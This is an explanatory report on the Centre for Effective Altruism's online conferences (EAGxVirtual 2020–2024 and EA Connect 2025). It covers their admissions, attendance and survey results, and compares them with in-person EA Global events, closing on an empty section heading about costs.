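# EAGxVirtual and in-person EA Global: whom the online conferences reached and what attendees gained

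## What EAGxVirtual was and its place among CEA's conferences

EAGxVirtual was an online conference for people interested in effective altruism, a philosophy and social movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how they can help others most. It took place four times, in June 2020 and in the autumn of 2022, 2023 and 2024. The Centre for Effective Altruism's event page, *EAGxVirtual 2023* (2023), describes the movement's aim as finding out which of the world's problems are most pressing and how best to solve them, and then acting on the answer. Commonly proposed priorities are global health, animal welfare and existential risk (threats to humanity's survival).

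The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) is the non-profit behind the movement's main conference series. Besides events, CEA works on local groups, courses and online services, as its director of community growth describes in *Growing requires growth*.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs EA Global itself, and its staff choose the content, decide on applications and manage the production. The conference lasts two or three days and brings together several hundred to more than a thousand people from around the world. CEA intends it mainly for people who already understand the core ideas of effective altruism well and are acting on them, many in their jobs.

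An EAGx conference is about as long as EA Global, but local organisers run it and choose the speakers and attendees, while CEA provides money, advice and the event app. The "x" follows TEDx, the community-run offshoot of the TED talks. The audience is broader than at EA Global and mostly comes from the surrounding country or region. In 2024, CEA added a smaller format, the EA Summit, which lasts one day. Local organisers run these too, and most attendees are new to EA ideas. According to *Upcoming EA conferences in 2025* (2025), Summits typically have no formal application and spend more time on orientation and less on structured networking.

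EAGxVirtual only partly fits this scheme. It was an EAGx because community organisers ran it with CEA's support, but it was not tied to a region. It was as long as a full conference and had a comparable programme, but from 2023 it admitted complete newcomers, as Summits later did.

### What an attendee did

*Curious about EAGxVirtual?* (Sasha, Dion and Ollie, 2023) invited questions about the event on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Two weeks before the 2023 conference, a reader asked what happens there. According to the reply, attendees mainly watch talks, have one-on-one meetings, explore a virtual venue and go to meetups or socials, though they divide their time among these very differently.

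Talks and workshops ran as live streams in Swapcard, the app that CEA also uses for its in-person conferences. Attendees fill in a profile there with what they do, what they would like to discuss and what help they can offer. They search other profiles and request one-on-ones, which are private meetings at an agreed time, held by video call online or at an agreed place at an in-person conference. Attendees use these meetings to get advice, give it or catch up with a friend.

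The organisers used Gather Town to replace the chance encounters of an in-person conference, which a booking app does little to encourage. Gather Town is a website where each visitor moves an avatar around a map and talks to whoever is nearby. In an update titled *EAGxVirtual*, the 2022 team promised that the space would stay open throughout the conference, with spots for private conversations and rooms that groups could book.

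*Updates for EAGxVirtual 2024* (2024) reports that the career fair was the best-attended event of the 2023 conference. The organisers called the 2024 version an organisation fair and planned to hold it in Gather Town for ninety minutes on the Friday afternoon. Like the 2023 fair, it let attendees talk to organisations in the movement, many of which would also be available over the weekend in office hours (open question sessions) or for one-on-ones. The team also planned more than 20 meetups, each for people who shared a cause or a background. Most of these used Gatheround, a tool that puts people into small groups and gives them prompts to talk about. The most popular meetups of 2023 had included AI safety, farmed animal welfare and a group for professionals in mid or late career.

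The organisers scheduled EAGxVirtual around attendees' different time zones. The 2024 programme started at 9:00 UTC on Saturday and paused only from 2:00 to 7:00 on Sunday, so the first full day could run for 17 hours. The organisers told people they could come for a single day, and those who missed a talk could watch a recording.

Some people attended in groups. One organiser wrote in 2023 that they had booked two university rooms, one for watching sessions together and one for one-on-ones. Sasha and colleagues had heard of several groups with similar plans, and thought these would be especially useful where home internet is unreliable. By 2024 the conference team was encouraging local groups to hold watch parties.

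### The two survey measures

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) judges its events largely by the connections people make at them, because past surveys, including one by the funder Open Philanthropy, pointed to connections between individuals as the main source of the events' impact (*CEA's events team*, 2021). Its post-event survey therefore asks about new connections. CEA defines a new connection as someone the attendee now feels comfortable asking for a favour, so a pleasant chat would not normally count.

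CEA estimates the total number of connections made at an event by multiplying the average that survey respondents report by the number of attendees. But the people who respond tend to be the most involved. Suppose 1,000 people attend, and only the 200 most involved respond, reporting six new connections each. CEA's estimate would be 6,000, but if the other 800 people made one connection each, the true total would be 2,000. CEA acknowledges that its method overestimates, and expects the error to be larger for online events, where attendees' involvement varies more and fewer people complete the survey. Comparisons on this measure therefore probably favor the online conferences.

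The other measure is likelihood to recommend. Attendees rate from 0 to 10 how likely they are to recommend the event to a friend or colleague with similar interests, and CEA reports the average. *A reflection on EA Global London* (2025) gives the wording used for EA Global.

Likelihood-to-recommend scores are hard to interpret. At CEA's request, SEADS (Swiss EA Data Science), a group of effective altruists who take on data projects, analysed surveys from conferences between 2018 and 2020. (SEADS gives the scale as 1 to 10, which makes little difference to averages near the top.) At the in-person events, answers about community, such as whether people felt welcome and how many new people they had met, predicted the score better than answers about talks or logistics did, but the models accounted for only 13 to 21 per cent of the variation in scores. Likelihood to recommend was also not closely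 correlated with overall satisfaction, although CEA had expected it to be. SEADS warned that these were correlations, and people who enjoyed a conference may have remembered it as more welcoming. The score is perhaps best read as a sign of how much attendees liked an event for what it was. Someone who spent a few hours at a laptop and someone who flew to London for three days could both answer 9 despite getting very different amounts out of it.

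### From March 2020 to November 2024

CEA held its first online conference on 21 and 22 March 2020, after the coronavirus pandemic forced it to cancel the EA Global due in San Francisco that month. It had about two weeks to prepare. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *EA Global* (2020) describes a broadcast of four hours a day, open to everyone, and threads on the EA Forum where anyone could ask speakers questions. One-on-ones took place in Grip, a networking app that had just added a virtual meeting room, and only people already admitted to and registered for the San Francisco event could use it. Opinions of the content predicted likelihood to recommend this event better than the community answers did, an exception to the usual pattern in the SEADS analysis. SEADS suggested that the talks may have been unusually good or the networking weaker than usual.

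The first EAGxVirtual followed on 12–14 June 2020. Effective altruism groups in Berlin, Leipzig and Hamburg organised it with CEA and Effektiv Spenden, a German organisation that promotes effective giving. They made one-on-ones the main focus and spread the programme across all time zones. Unlike the later editions, it was not free. *Applications are open for EAGxVirtual 2020* (2020) asked people to pay what they wanted, with a minimum of $5 and a suggested price of $40, which the organisers estimated would cover their costs if everyone paid it. SEADS noted that this event added an icebreaker session and more moderators in the shared chat workspace. Community answers were again the best predictor of the score. The two events differed in too many ways to tell whether those additions were the cause.

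There was no EAGxVirtual in 2021, but CEA held a free online conference called EA Global: Reconnect on 20–21 March, which it advertised in *Apply now for EA Global*. In October, it also ran an online event alongside EA Global in London.

EAGxVirtual returned on 21–23 October 2022, after in-person conferences had resumed and the original reason for meeting online had gone. EA Anywhere, an online effective altruism group, now hosted it with support from CEA's events team. On the event page, the Centre for Effective Altruism's *EAGxVirtual 2022* (2022), the organisers justified the online format by citing continued high engagement with online events and the chance to include people who couldn't attend in person or preferred to meet online.

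In *Apply now*, their call for applicants that year, the organisers said their main goal was "to overcome the boundaries that may be holding us back". The boundaries they had in mind were language, travel restrictions, not knowing what opportunities exist, and people's doubts about what they could achieve. They planned practical sessions that would be useful outside Western countries, and an ambassador programme to connect attendees with more experienced members of the movement.

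The organiser who wrote the announcement had been active in effective altruism since 2018 but attended no in-person conference before 2022 because of visa restrictions and the cost of travel. Before the 2020 online conference, the organiser knew hardly anyone in the movement abroad. They came away from that weekend with feedback on business ideas, a strategy for a national group and news of a fellowship in Geneva, which they later joined. The announcement also describes an attendee in Colombia who learned at the 2020 conference that the movement was interested in how institutions make decisions, and who later got a job at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. Organisers choose such stories to attract applicants, so the stories are not evidence of how often this happens. But they make clear that the organisers hoped people kept away from other conferences by visas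 or money would meet someone useful.

EA Anywhere hosted the conference again on 17–19 November 2023. *Save the date* (2023) gives its aims as helping attendees identify their next steps, wherever they live, and strengthening bonds within the global community. In *Apply now*, Berezhnoi, Tan, Challouf and colleagues (2023) emphasized acting on the ideas over learning about them, and noted that the right action may depend on where people live and their career stage. Friday was now set aside for introductory sessions for newcomers, followed by the career fair.

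The last edition ran on 15–17 November 2024. In *Apply now to EAGxVirtual 2024* (2024), the organisers again gave geographical barriers as the reason for holding the conference online. They expanded the scheme that matched newcomers with experienced members, which had become a mentorship programme. They also hoped for more mid-career people and more people who had spent several years in the movement. This makes sense for a conference that relied on one-on-ones, because newcomers looking for advice need somebody there who can give it.

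### EA Connect in 2025

In 2025 CEA announced an online conference called EA Connect for 5–7 December. A reader on the EA Forum asked whether this was a rebranding of EAGxVirtual or a different kind of event. Kiran Sargent (2025), replying for the organisers, said the format would be "very similar", with talks, workshops, networking and mentorship, but CEA's own team would organise the event, which would no longer be an EAGx. Sargent added that the organisers "wanted to establish EA Connect as its own event series under CEA."

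In September 2025, CEA's calendar, *Upcoming conferences*, reflected this by listing EA Connect under its own heading, separate from both EA Global and the EAGx conferences. Sargent's short reply gave no further reason for the change. It came while CEA was trying to expand; *CEA is growing again*, from February 2026, describes community growth as a key part of the organisation's strategy for 2025 and 2026.

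The early plans support the claim of similarity. On the event page, *EA Connect 2025* (Centre for Effective Altruism, 2025), the organisers promised an organisation fair, a mentorship programme and more than 20 meetups, mostly in Gatheround, much as they had the year before.

The one-on-ones changed more than Sargent's reply suggests. Two weeks before the event, CEA explained in *EA Connect 2025* (2025) that it had divided attendees into two groups. People who had never attended an EA Global or EAGx conference were on the Foundation Path and could request meetings only with mentors. Anyone accepted to one of those conferences since 2022 was on the Collaboration Path and could request meetings with others on that path and with the newcomers, but not with the mentors. Everyone could see all the profiles and message anyone.

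CEA reasoned that attendees value one-on-ones most, and that experienced people want to meet their peers while newcomers need guidance. It had recruited around 120 mentors and cut their meetings to 15 minutes so that each could see more people, but it warned that some newcomers might still not get a meeting. In 2022 the organisers had asked experienced attendees to encourage first-timers to approach them. At EA Connect a first-timer could still write to an experienced attendee who was not a mentor, but the experienced attendee had to book any meeting.

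## Who could attend and who came: admission and attendance records

CEA let everyone into EA Connect but limited whom attendees could book meetings with, whereas for EA Global it decides who may attend.

### Getting into EA Global

One member of CEA's admissions team reads each application, and one or two others look at borderline cases. *EA Global admissions bar* explains that applicants should understand the core ideas of effective altruism, though they may disagree with them if they give reasons. They should also be well placed to act on those ideas in their careers or to help others do so. CEA may reject someone who mainly wants to meet like-minded people, because it regards EA Global as a professional networking event. Since 2024, it has asked for less knowledge of effective altruism from people with long work experience.

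CEA approves most applicants. It approved 68 per cent of 1,414 applicants in 2019, about 76 per cent in both 2022 and 2023, and 84 per cent of 3,460 in 2024. The 2024 figure surprised several readers on the EA Forum, and CEA suspects that many people who would clearly qualify never apply because they think the admission standard is higher than it is.

Successful applicants then pay $500 for a default ticket, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), up from the £200 listed in *EA Global 2023 applications are now open*. CEA offers reduced and free tickets, and students and people looking for work can request a free one when they apply. It also pays for some people's travel, but cannot approve every request. CEA provides letters for people who need a visa, but does not advise them on the application.

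Cost may keep out about as many people as selection does. Based on its approval rate, CEA turned down roughly 540 applicants in 2024. That year, 216 people cancelled their tickets because they could not afford to attend, and 360 people did not come to the Bay Area or London conferences after CEA refused them travel support. The two groups may overlap, and some of the 360 may have had other reasons for not coming. But neither number includes people who never applied because they could not pay for a flight or expected to be refused a visa. CEA has since tried to give travel money only to people who could not come without it. *A reflection on EA Global London* reports that attendees at the 2025 London conference used about 98 per cent of the travel support CEA had approved, compared with 70 to 75 per cent in the past.

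Most EAGx conferences have a free option, but their regional focus makes them little help to someone whose region has none.

### The argument over open admission

The blogger Scott Alexander (2022) argued in *Open EA Global* that CEA should admit anyone who wants to come. He took the conference's small size to be a choice, since the previous EA Global had drawn about 1,500 people and the American Psychiatric Association's last conference 10,000. He doubted that anyone could reliably identify promising people. In his early twenties he was teaching introductory English for a Japanese company, and he thought he would have looked less promising then than anyone in a student group that later asked him for advice. He also thought that selection favours people whose work fits the movement's current ideas, even though the movement is supposed to be looking for causes it has missed.

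Alexander also worried that conscientious people exclude themselves. He did not apply because he thought he would take a keen student's place. When he mentioned this in a group of five, two of the others said they had stopped applying for similar reasons.

CEA's lead on EA Global replied that there was no fixed number of places and that everyone above the bar got in. The misunderstanding was natural, since CEA's acceptance email asked people who could not come to free their spot for another applicant. The lead also defended selection, arguing that one-on-ones are the main point of EA Global and that newcomers often do better to learn about the ideas first. The experienced people whom others most want to meet, the lead said, might be less eager to come to an open event. CEA sometimes heard this complaint, according to the reply, but people find it hard to make in public because it can sound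 elitist. The lead added that applications help CEA keep out people who have caused problems before.

Alexander responded with an estimate that he called totally made up. He supposed that CEA rejects 1,000 people a year, that 5 per cent of them leave the movement because of it, and that another 5 per cent leave but would have stayed if they had attended a good conference. The movement would then lose 100 people a year. His figure of 1,000 was a reasonable guess, since CEA's figures imply about 1,440 rejections in 2022, but he had no evidence for the two percentages, which affect the result just as much. CEA said that rejection did discourage people, but that the effect was relatively small and that it was more concerned about people who never apply.

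A reader later asked why a conference that accepts 84 per cent of applicants does not accept everyone. CEA answered that without an admissions bar, many more people it would now reject would apply. It was especially worried that unplanned conversations, at lunch or at meetups, would become less useful if the average attendee were a worse fit.

This argument is reasonable for an in-person conference but much weaker online, where there are fewer chance encounters and attendees can decline a video call. In *Who's interested in an EA unconference style virtual convening* (2022), a forum discussion, someone asked why EAGxVirtual needed applications at all. Someone who worked with CEA's events staff guessed that they were meant to screen out people likely to cause problems. The person who had asked thought some of the application questions were more like a test of loyalty to the cause.

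### From applications to open registration

The online conferences became more open. In 2022, the Centre for Effective Altruism's event page asked applicants for some familiarity with the key ideas of effective altruism, for example from an introductory course or a book, but encouraged anyone unsure to apply. Berezhnoi, Tan and colleagues (2023) dropped this requirement in *Apply now EAGxVirtual 17-19 November*. They set no cap, intended to approve most applications, and described the conference "as close to the proposals of Open EA Global as we can get." The 2024 team kept this policy.

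EA Connect also began with applications. In *Save the date*, published in August 2025, CEA told people it had accepted to another of its events that year that they were extremely likely to get in. By late November, according to *EA Connect 2025*, CEA had opened registration to everyone, and signing up took about a minute.

Some people hesitated even when a conference was free and had no cap. AllisonA, Berezhnoi and colleagues (2024), in *EAGxVirtual 2024*, listed the doubts people had raised with them. Some did not feel qualified, and others did not want to take anyone's place, a worry Alexander shared. Others could not commit to a whole weekend or had found earlier online events disappointing. The organisers responded by streaming the talks publicly, so that anyone could watch without registering, but kept one-on-ones, meetups and office hours for registered attendees.

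### How many people came

The published figures mix applications, registrations and attendance, so the table below lists them separately. The attendance figures for 2024 and 2025 come from *CEA is growing again* and cover all of CEA's virtual events in each year, but the annual online conference probably accounts for most or all of that attendance.

| Conference | Applications or registrations | Attendance | Countries |
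|---|---|---|---|
| EAGxVirtual 2022 | 600+ applications before the deadline | 900 | 75 |
| EAGxVirtual 2023 | 1,400 registrations | 1,300+ | 70+ among early applicants |
| EAGxVirtual 2024 | 900+ applications before the deadline | 1,230 | 86 among registrants |
| EA Connect 2025 | 3,000+ registrations two weeks before | 2,630 | 75+ advertised |

The 2022 attendance figure comes from *Save the date*, the announcement of the 2023 conference. The sources disagree about 2023 attendance. Berezhnoi (2023) wrote in *Progress Open Thread* during the conference that more than 1,300 people had joined. The 2024 organisers wrote in *Apply now to EAGxVirtual 2024* that 1,400 people had registered, while Dion and Malone (2024) wrote of over 1,400 attendees in *Apply to help run EAGxSingapore or EAGxVirtual!*. Dion and Malone may have used the registration figure by mistake, but Berezhnoi was writing early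 on the last day, so a few more people could have joined afterwards.

On either figure, attendance fell in 2024, although Dion and Malone had expected 1,500 or more attendees. It then more than doubled in 2025. Open registration may explain much of the increase, but CEA had also taken over the event and was investing more in outreach, so the effect of dropping applications is hard to isolate. If all 2,630 attendees were at EA Connect, at most 88 per cent of those who registered attended. The real share was probably lower, because people could register until two days before the event.

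Online attendance in 2025 was not far below that of EA Global, where CEA counted 2,943 different people across three conferences, including 1,596 at the largest, in London. But headcounts overstate how much people took part in the online event, EA Connect, compared with EA Global. CEA told people they could drop in to EA Connect for a few hours, so someone who watched a single talk could count the same as someone who spent a weekend in London.

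### Low- and middle-income countries

The 2022 organisers had cited visas, travel costs and language as reasons people might find it hard to travel to a conference, and Berezhnoi and colleagues added work, health and family. Dion and Malone particularly hoped to reach people with no local effective altruism community.

Many of these barriers are higher in poorer countries. Before the pandemic, attending a conference in one of three established scientific series cost scientists from Africa, on average, between 80 and 250 per cent of their country's annual GDP per person, compared with about 3 per cent for Americans. Online conferences remove the need for flights and visas, but they do little to reduce language barriers and require a good internet connection.

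It would be useful to know how many attendees lived in low- and middle-income countries, but neither CEA nor the organisers seem to have published attendance at any of the online conferences by country or income group. The organisers did post maps of where applicants came from in 2022 and 2023.

The number of countries does not show how many registrants came from each. AllisonA and colleagues reported that registrants in 2024 came from 86 countries, 27 of which had only one registrant. If 1,230 people registered, the same as the number who attended, those 27 countries would account for about 2 per cent of registrants. If another 56 countries had two registrants each, the remaining three would have 1,091, or 89 per cent of the total. Those three could be the United States, Britain and Germany, or India, Nigeria and the Philippines, and the count would still be 86. An in-person conference can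 also draw from many countries. An analysis of EA Global London 2024 posted on the EA Forum covered 62.

In a comment on Berezhnoi's thread, a CEA staff member who ran a workshop for first-timers in 2023 recalled attendees from twelve countries: India, Indonesia, Ethiopia and nine rich countries in Europe and North America. The list is probably incomplete and doesn't include the number of attendees from each country.

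The evidence is better for some in-person EAGx conferences. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Our first conferences in Latin America and India*, 163 people attended EAGxIndia in Jaipur, about 70 per cent of them from within India. More than 200 attended EAGxLatAm in Mexico City, and judging by the shares in *Celebrating EAGxLatAm and EAGxIndia*, about half came from Mexico, Colombia and Brazil. So each conference drew 100 or more people from middle-income countries. If the aim is to reach such countries, a regional EAGx may be a fairer comparison for EAGxVirtual than EA Global is.

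But regional conferences don't reach everyone either. Around 50 applicants cancelled their places at a later Latin American conference for lack of funding. CEA is also unlikely to hold a conference in a country where only one person registers for a free online event, so meeting online may be that person's only realistic option.

*'Going virtual' sees international conference cut carbon emissions by 425 tons* (2022) reports on a study, led by the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, of a conference on agriculture, nutrition and health that moved online in 2020 and 2021. Attendance from low- and middle-income countries rose significantly, even though the in-person conference had already alternated between Africa and Asia. But that conference serves an established profession with many members in those regions, and effective altruism may not have as many people there who would attend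 if they could. The study makes the organisers' claim more plausible, but because it covered a different conference, it is not evidence of how far EAGxVirtual achieved what they claimed.

### Who could meet whom at EA Connect

In 2022, Alexander suggested a compromise of opening EA Global to everyone but restricting the networking app. CEA's lead on the conference objected that different levels of access might make some people feel even more like "second-class citizens." Three years later, CEA adopted a version of the idea for EA Connect, although newcomers also got something that experienced attendees did not.

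The Centre for Effective Altruism said on its event site that it limited newcomers on the Foundation Path to meetings with mentors because newcomers at past conferences had gained more from structured mentorship than from unguided networking, but it gave no figures. According to the forum post, experienced attendees, on the Collaboration Path, could book meetings with newcomers as well as each other, so that people who were hiring or looking for collaborators could approach anyone promising. The event site mentioned only meetings between people on the Collaboration Path.

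CEA's two descriptions also defined experienced attendees differently. The forum post counted people accepted to an EA Global or EAGx conference in 2022–2025, while the event site counted those accepted to one in 2024–2026. EAGxVirtual was an EAGx conference, so it presumably counted. If so, someone whose only conference was EAGxVirtual 2022 or 2023 could book other experienced attendees under the forum post's rule but only mentors under the site's.

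Anyone could register for EA Connect, but booking a meeting with a peer depended largely on having been accepted to another conference. Acceptance was enough, even if a visa problem had then kept the person away. Someone who had been involved for years but had never applied, perhaps because they could not afford to travel, would start on the Foundation Path with the newcomers. They could ask CEA to move them, or apply to EA Global 2026 and switch if they got in.

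CEA expected more than 1,500 newcomers but had only about 120 mentors. One 15-minute meeting for each of 1,500 newcomers would have averaged just over three hours per mentor, which was feasible over three days if every mentor had the time and requests were spread evenly. If each mentor had offered only two hours, there would have been time for 960 meetings, enough for 64 per cent of the newcomers. CEA also suggested that people might join "a couple" of mentor calls, and two per newcomer would have averaged more than six hours per mentor. CEA warned that some newcomers might not get a meeting, but they could still go to the talks, office hours and meetups, and to speed friending, a series of short introductions to other attendees.

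## What attendees reported after online and in-person events

### The first comparison, in 2020

CEA ran all its events online in 2020, including its two main conferences. Attendees' average likelihood to recommend was 7.82 for the March conference, a hurried replacement for EA Global in San Francisco, and 8.44 for EAGxVirtual in June. According to Dalton (2020) in *CEA's 2020 Annual Review*, in-person EA Global conferences normally scored 8.2 to 8.5, so the March score was low and the June score was typical. CEA credited the improvement to lessons it had learned in March.

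Chance could account for some of these differences. SEADS counted 122 people who gave their gender in the March survey, 350 in June and 345 at EA Global London in 2019, which scored 8.51. If about as many people answered the question about recommending the event, the gap between London and March is more than three times its standard error (roughly, the difference chance alone would typically produce), while the gap between London and June is only about half its standard error. Opinions also varied more online, especially in March.

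The number of new connections fell much further than the scores did. Attendees reported 4.4 each in March and 4.9 in June. CEA (2020) compared the March figure with 9.6 at London in 2019, and reported that only 37 per cent of attendees had made five or more connections, against 80 per cent in London. But the March event replaced the San Francisco conference, where attendees reported only 7.2 each in 2019. Depending on which events one compares, people made 46 to 68 per cent as many connections online as in person.

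A reader from EA Israel asked on the EA Forum how EAGxVirtual compared with London 2019 for similar people, such as those who had already been to two EA Globals. Comparing similar people was important because EAGxVirtual had a broader audience. CEA replied with charts of several outcomes, which showed that EAGxVirtual had changed more minds, particularly among first-time attendees, and that CEA's online events had done more than San Francisco 2019 to keep people motivated. According to Dalton, a third of respondents at EAGxVirtual changed their mind about something and half changed their plans. CEA wrote in its July update that the changes of plan were minor.

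The results for important connections are less clear. CEA's *Wrap Report* defined these as connections related to, for example, a possible job, funding or a future collaboration. It said that fewer people had made one than at London 2019, but also that the two formats differed little in whether attendees made at least one. In-person events probably had an advantage here too, but a much smaller one than in the number of new connections.

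First-timers made fewer connections than returning attendees. The reader suggested that they might book fewer one-on-ones, spend less time at the conference or care more about the talks. Other attendees might also be less interested in meeting them than in meeting experienced people, and might refer fewer contacts to them. Nobody tested these explanations, but most would also apply in person. If so, a conference with many newcomers would produce fewer connections per person in either format, and some of the 2020 gap came from who attended.

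Online attendees also did less. Dalton's estimates for EAGxVirtual imply about three and a half hours of talks per person. The networking app recorded 2,495 meetings among 1,389 users, which is between three and four per user if every meeting involved two people.

### Both formats at once, in 2021

CEA held EA Global in London on 29–31 October 2021, with about 900 people attending in person and 630 online. The table shows the results alongside those of the earlier conferences.

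| Conference | Format | Likelihood to recommend | New connections each |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA Global San Francisco 2019 | In person | 8.21 | 7.2 |
| EA Global London 2019 | In person | 8.51 | 9.6 |
| EA Global, March 2020 | Online | 7.82 | 4.4 |
| EAGxVirtual, June 2020 | Online | 8.44 | 4.9 |
| EA Global London 2021 | In person | 9.1 | 10.24 |
| EA Global London 2021 | Online, alongside the above | 8.1 | 2.41 |

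Multiplying the average connections per attendee by attendance gives about 9,200 connections in person and 1,500 online. Online attendees were 41 per cent of all attendees but made only 14 per cent of the connections.

CEA also reported a net promoter score of 73 in person and 29 online. This is the percentage of respondents who answer 9 or 10 to the question about recommending the event, minus the percentage who answer 0 to 6, so at least 73 per cent of in-person respondents must have given a 9 or 10. The score is very sensitive to small differences near the top of the scale. Changing an answer from 8 to 9 raises it, while changing one from 0 to 6 has no effect. In *EAGxAmsterdam 2025*, a review of a conference he had led, Herbert doubted that the score measures exactly what it is meant to, but thought it a reasonable guide to overall quality.

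Online conferences can do better than the London results suggest. Online attendees in London made about half as many connections each as people had at EAGxVirtual in 2020, which had a net promoter score of 43. Shortly before the London conference, CEA forecast that 850 online attendees would make 4 connections each, or 3,400 in total, but the actual total was less than half of that. The in-person total exceeded CEA's forecast of 7,885 connections.

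In the few weeks before the conference, an understaffed events team added the online event and doubled the in-person capacity from about 500 to 1,000. CEA ran 22 sessions in London, but only some were streamed or paired with a session for online attendees. CEA said afterwards that the online event had underperformed and that it had not optimised that event.

A CEA staff member argued on the EA Forum that hybrid events generally have this problem. The people online attendees want to meet are busy at the venue, and the organisers have to split their attention and mostly give it to the in-person side. Attendees are also more often confused about how everything works. The staff member preferred separate conferences, and CEA supported a separate EAGxVirtual the following year. One reader argued for keeping hybrid events, having joined online because of a clash with other travel and made a few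 valuable connections. The reader added that disability, health problems or caring for relatives can keep people at home. But a separate online conference would meet most of those needs too.

The hybrid format may explain only part of the drop from 4.9 connections to 2.41. In June 2020, everyone had to meet online, including people who would normally have flown to a conference, whereas in October 2021 many of the keenest were in London. A separate online conference would have the organisers' full attention, but it would still lose some of those people to in-person events. The 2020 figures may therefore be too optimistic for a fully online conference held today.

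### Who answered, and who chose to travel

All these figures come from survey respondents. In London, 74 per cent of in-person attendees responded, compared with 39 per cent of those online. Organisers can be more persuasive in person, and one attendee joked that CEA had withheld the vegan dinner until people completed the survey.

Attendees who did not respond were probably less involved. If they made half as many connections as those who did, the in-person average would fall from 10.24 to about 8.9, and the online average from 2.41 to about 1.7. In-person attendees would then have made more than five times as many connections as online attendees, rather than a little over four times.

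CEA checked for this bias among in-person attendees. It offered free books to people who completed the survey, and those who responded before it announced the offer did not report more connections than those who responded later. This makes the in-person total somewhat more credible, although people who never responded could still be different. CEA reported no such check for online attendees. Response rates for the 2020 online events may have been even lower, since the 350 people SEADS counted for EAGxVirtual were only a quarter of its attendees.

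In-person conferences do not always get high response rates either. *A reflection on EA Global London* reports an average likelihood to recommend of 9.07 for the 2025 conference, about the same as in 2021, but only 523 of the 1,596 attendees (33 per cent) responded, a lower rate than for the online side in 2021.

CEA also did not assign people to a format, a problem that a better survey would not solve. Somebody who travels to London has set aside the weekend and has a strong reason to fill it with meetings, while somebody at home may have chosen to attend online because they had only an afternoon free. The person at home might have made more than 2.41 connections in London, but probably fewer than the average attendee there.

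### Whether connections are the right thing to count

The 2021 results also started an argument about the measure itself. A commenter who had attended several EA Globals objected that CEA was counting connections and ignoring their quality. The commenter imagined a conference made up only of juniors looking for opportunities and seniors with some to offer. If CEA doubles the number of juniors, they will meet many more of each other, and the total number of connections will rise. But seniors may meet fewer of each other and may need more meetings to find a suitable junior, so the number of useful connections could fall even as the total rises.

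The commenter also suspected that many of the connections people report at such events are a bit fake. They suggested asking attendees some months later whether they had followed up on them. Another reader proposed having people name their connections in the survey, then asking them a year later how many had proved valuable.

A member of CEA's events team replied that they basically agreed. They called the number of connections one of CEA's decent, measurable proxies, and said the team was looking for a way to count the connections that cause something good to happen. They added that about 80 per cent of attendees had made an important professional connection in 2021, much the same as at earlier conferences, which suggests that growth had not diluted the event very badly. CEA already planned to ask attendees again later, and did so for events in late 2022. By 2024 it was also asking EA Global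 attendees how many of their new connections might be impactful, though people can only guess at this days after a conference.

The objection matters for online events because they attract so many newcomers. A junior who meets five other juniors at EAGxVirtual adds five connections to the total, as does one who meets five potential employers at EA Global. If online connections are more often between juniors, the counts understate the in-person advantage. The 2020 results are some evidence against this, since the formats differed less in important connections than in connections overall. Neither those results nor the number of newcomers online is strong enough evidence to settle the question.

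Someone who worked on the EA Survey, a regular survey of people in the movement, asked which result in Open Philanthropy's survey had shown that connections were the main source of impact. CEA answered that it had mostly meant the qualitative responses. In the EA Survey, about 1.6 times as many people said they had made an important connection through EA Global or EAGx as said they had learned something important there. This is a modest lead for connections, and it doesn't show how much each was worth. Rodriguez (2023), in *How do attendees get value from EA community-building events?*, also found that attendees valued learning about careers and causes as well as new connections. CEA's main measure leaves out this learning, and talks lose less online than other parts of a conference.

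### What attendees described

Some online attendees gained a great deal. In the thread that Berezhnoi opened during the 2022 conference, one first-time attendee wrote that they had known only one or two people in the movement beforehand. They left knowing 10 to 15 people they would feel comfortable asking for a favour, at least as many as the average in-person attendee reported in London. They had also found a possible collaborator on farmed animal welfare.

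Another first-timer, who wanted to move into operations work, sent meeting requests to people in such jobs and was amazed at how many accepted. They found each meeting more valuable than they had expected all the meetings combined to be. Following one of the tips they received, they joined a database of people interested in operations roles, and a few days later they got an invitation to a closed hiring round.

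Two attendees applied to Charity Entrepreneurship, an organisation that trains charity founders, after a talk on starting a charity. A speaker at the same conference described a chance conversation in Gather Town with people from Moscow, Australia, India, Tanzania and Costa Rica, and thought a similar conversation would be hard to have in person.

In the 2023 thread, also started by Berezhnoi, one attendee recalled talking to an employee of the charity Mercy For Animals about food systems in Southeast Asia. The attendee thought they might have learned more from that conversation than from any other at an EA Global or EAGx event. Another attendee had hesitantly written to almost everyone with a particular affiliation and got more replies, and warmer ones, than expected.

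These case reports show only that such things can happen. The organisers had asked people to post if they had learned something useful, changed their plans or had a really good meeting. In 2022 the thread drew 14 comments, some of them replies, from a conference of almost 900 people. Someone who watched half a talk and left had little reason to post. Most of the benefits were also very recent. An application might not lead to a job, for example, and few people came back to report what had followed.

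### More talks and less emphasis on one-on-ones

CEA usually advises people at in-person conferences to focus on one-on-ones, since they can watch recordings of the talks later. But in 2024 AllisonA and colleagues, who organised EAGxVirtual, wrote that they were "less certain" one-on-ones were the best focus online, and announced a record of more than 100 content sessions. Many attendees were newcomers, so the team wanted to help them engage with the ideas and find people in their own region. Attendees could still book one-on-ones, and the organisers said they did not have all the answers yet.

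Berezhnoi, one of the organisers, added that most people never get round to watching recordings of talks they missed. An online conference can also invite speakers who could not travel to an in-person one.

The change fits what CEA found in 2020, when first-timers made fewer connections than others but were especially likely to change their minds. It also fits how CEA now classifies its events. In *CEA is growing again*, CEA counts attending an online event as exploring effective altruism, the same category as clicking a link in its newsletter, and attending an in-person EAGx as active involvement.

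Kubů, a mathematical physicist in Madrid, wrote an account of EA Connect 2025 that suggests what an attendee can get from content alone, since nearly everything he described came from talks and office hours. A comparison of what a million dollars buys in different causes made him consider giving part of his donations to pandemic preparedness, and during the event he pledged to donate 10 per cent of his income. He had been engaging with effective altruism since about 2020, so he may well have been close to pledging already.

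One-on-ones can also fail newcomers because the person they meet is unable to help, which more bookings would not fix. During the 2024 conference, several people asked to meet an experienced software engineer for advice on getting hired. He had not looked for a job in more than eight years, did not think he was good at giving such advice, and knew of nowhere better to send them. Berezhnoi confirmed that the movement's group for software engineers was no longer active, and could suggest only its old recordings and a data science group that sometimes held events. A year later, CEA recruited mentors for the newcomers at EA Connect.

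## Costs, results per dollar and the argument over continuing

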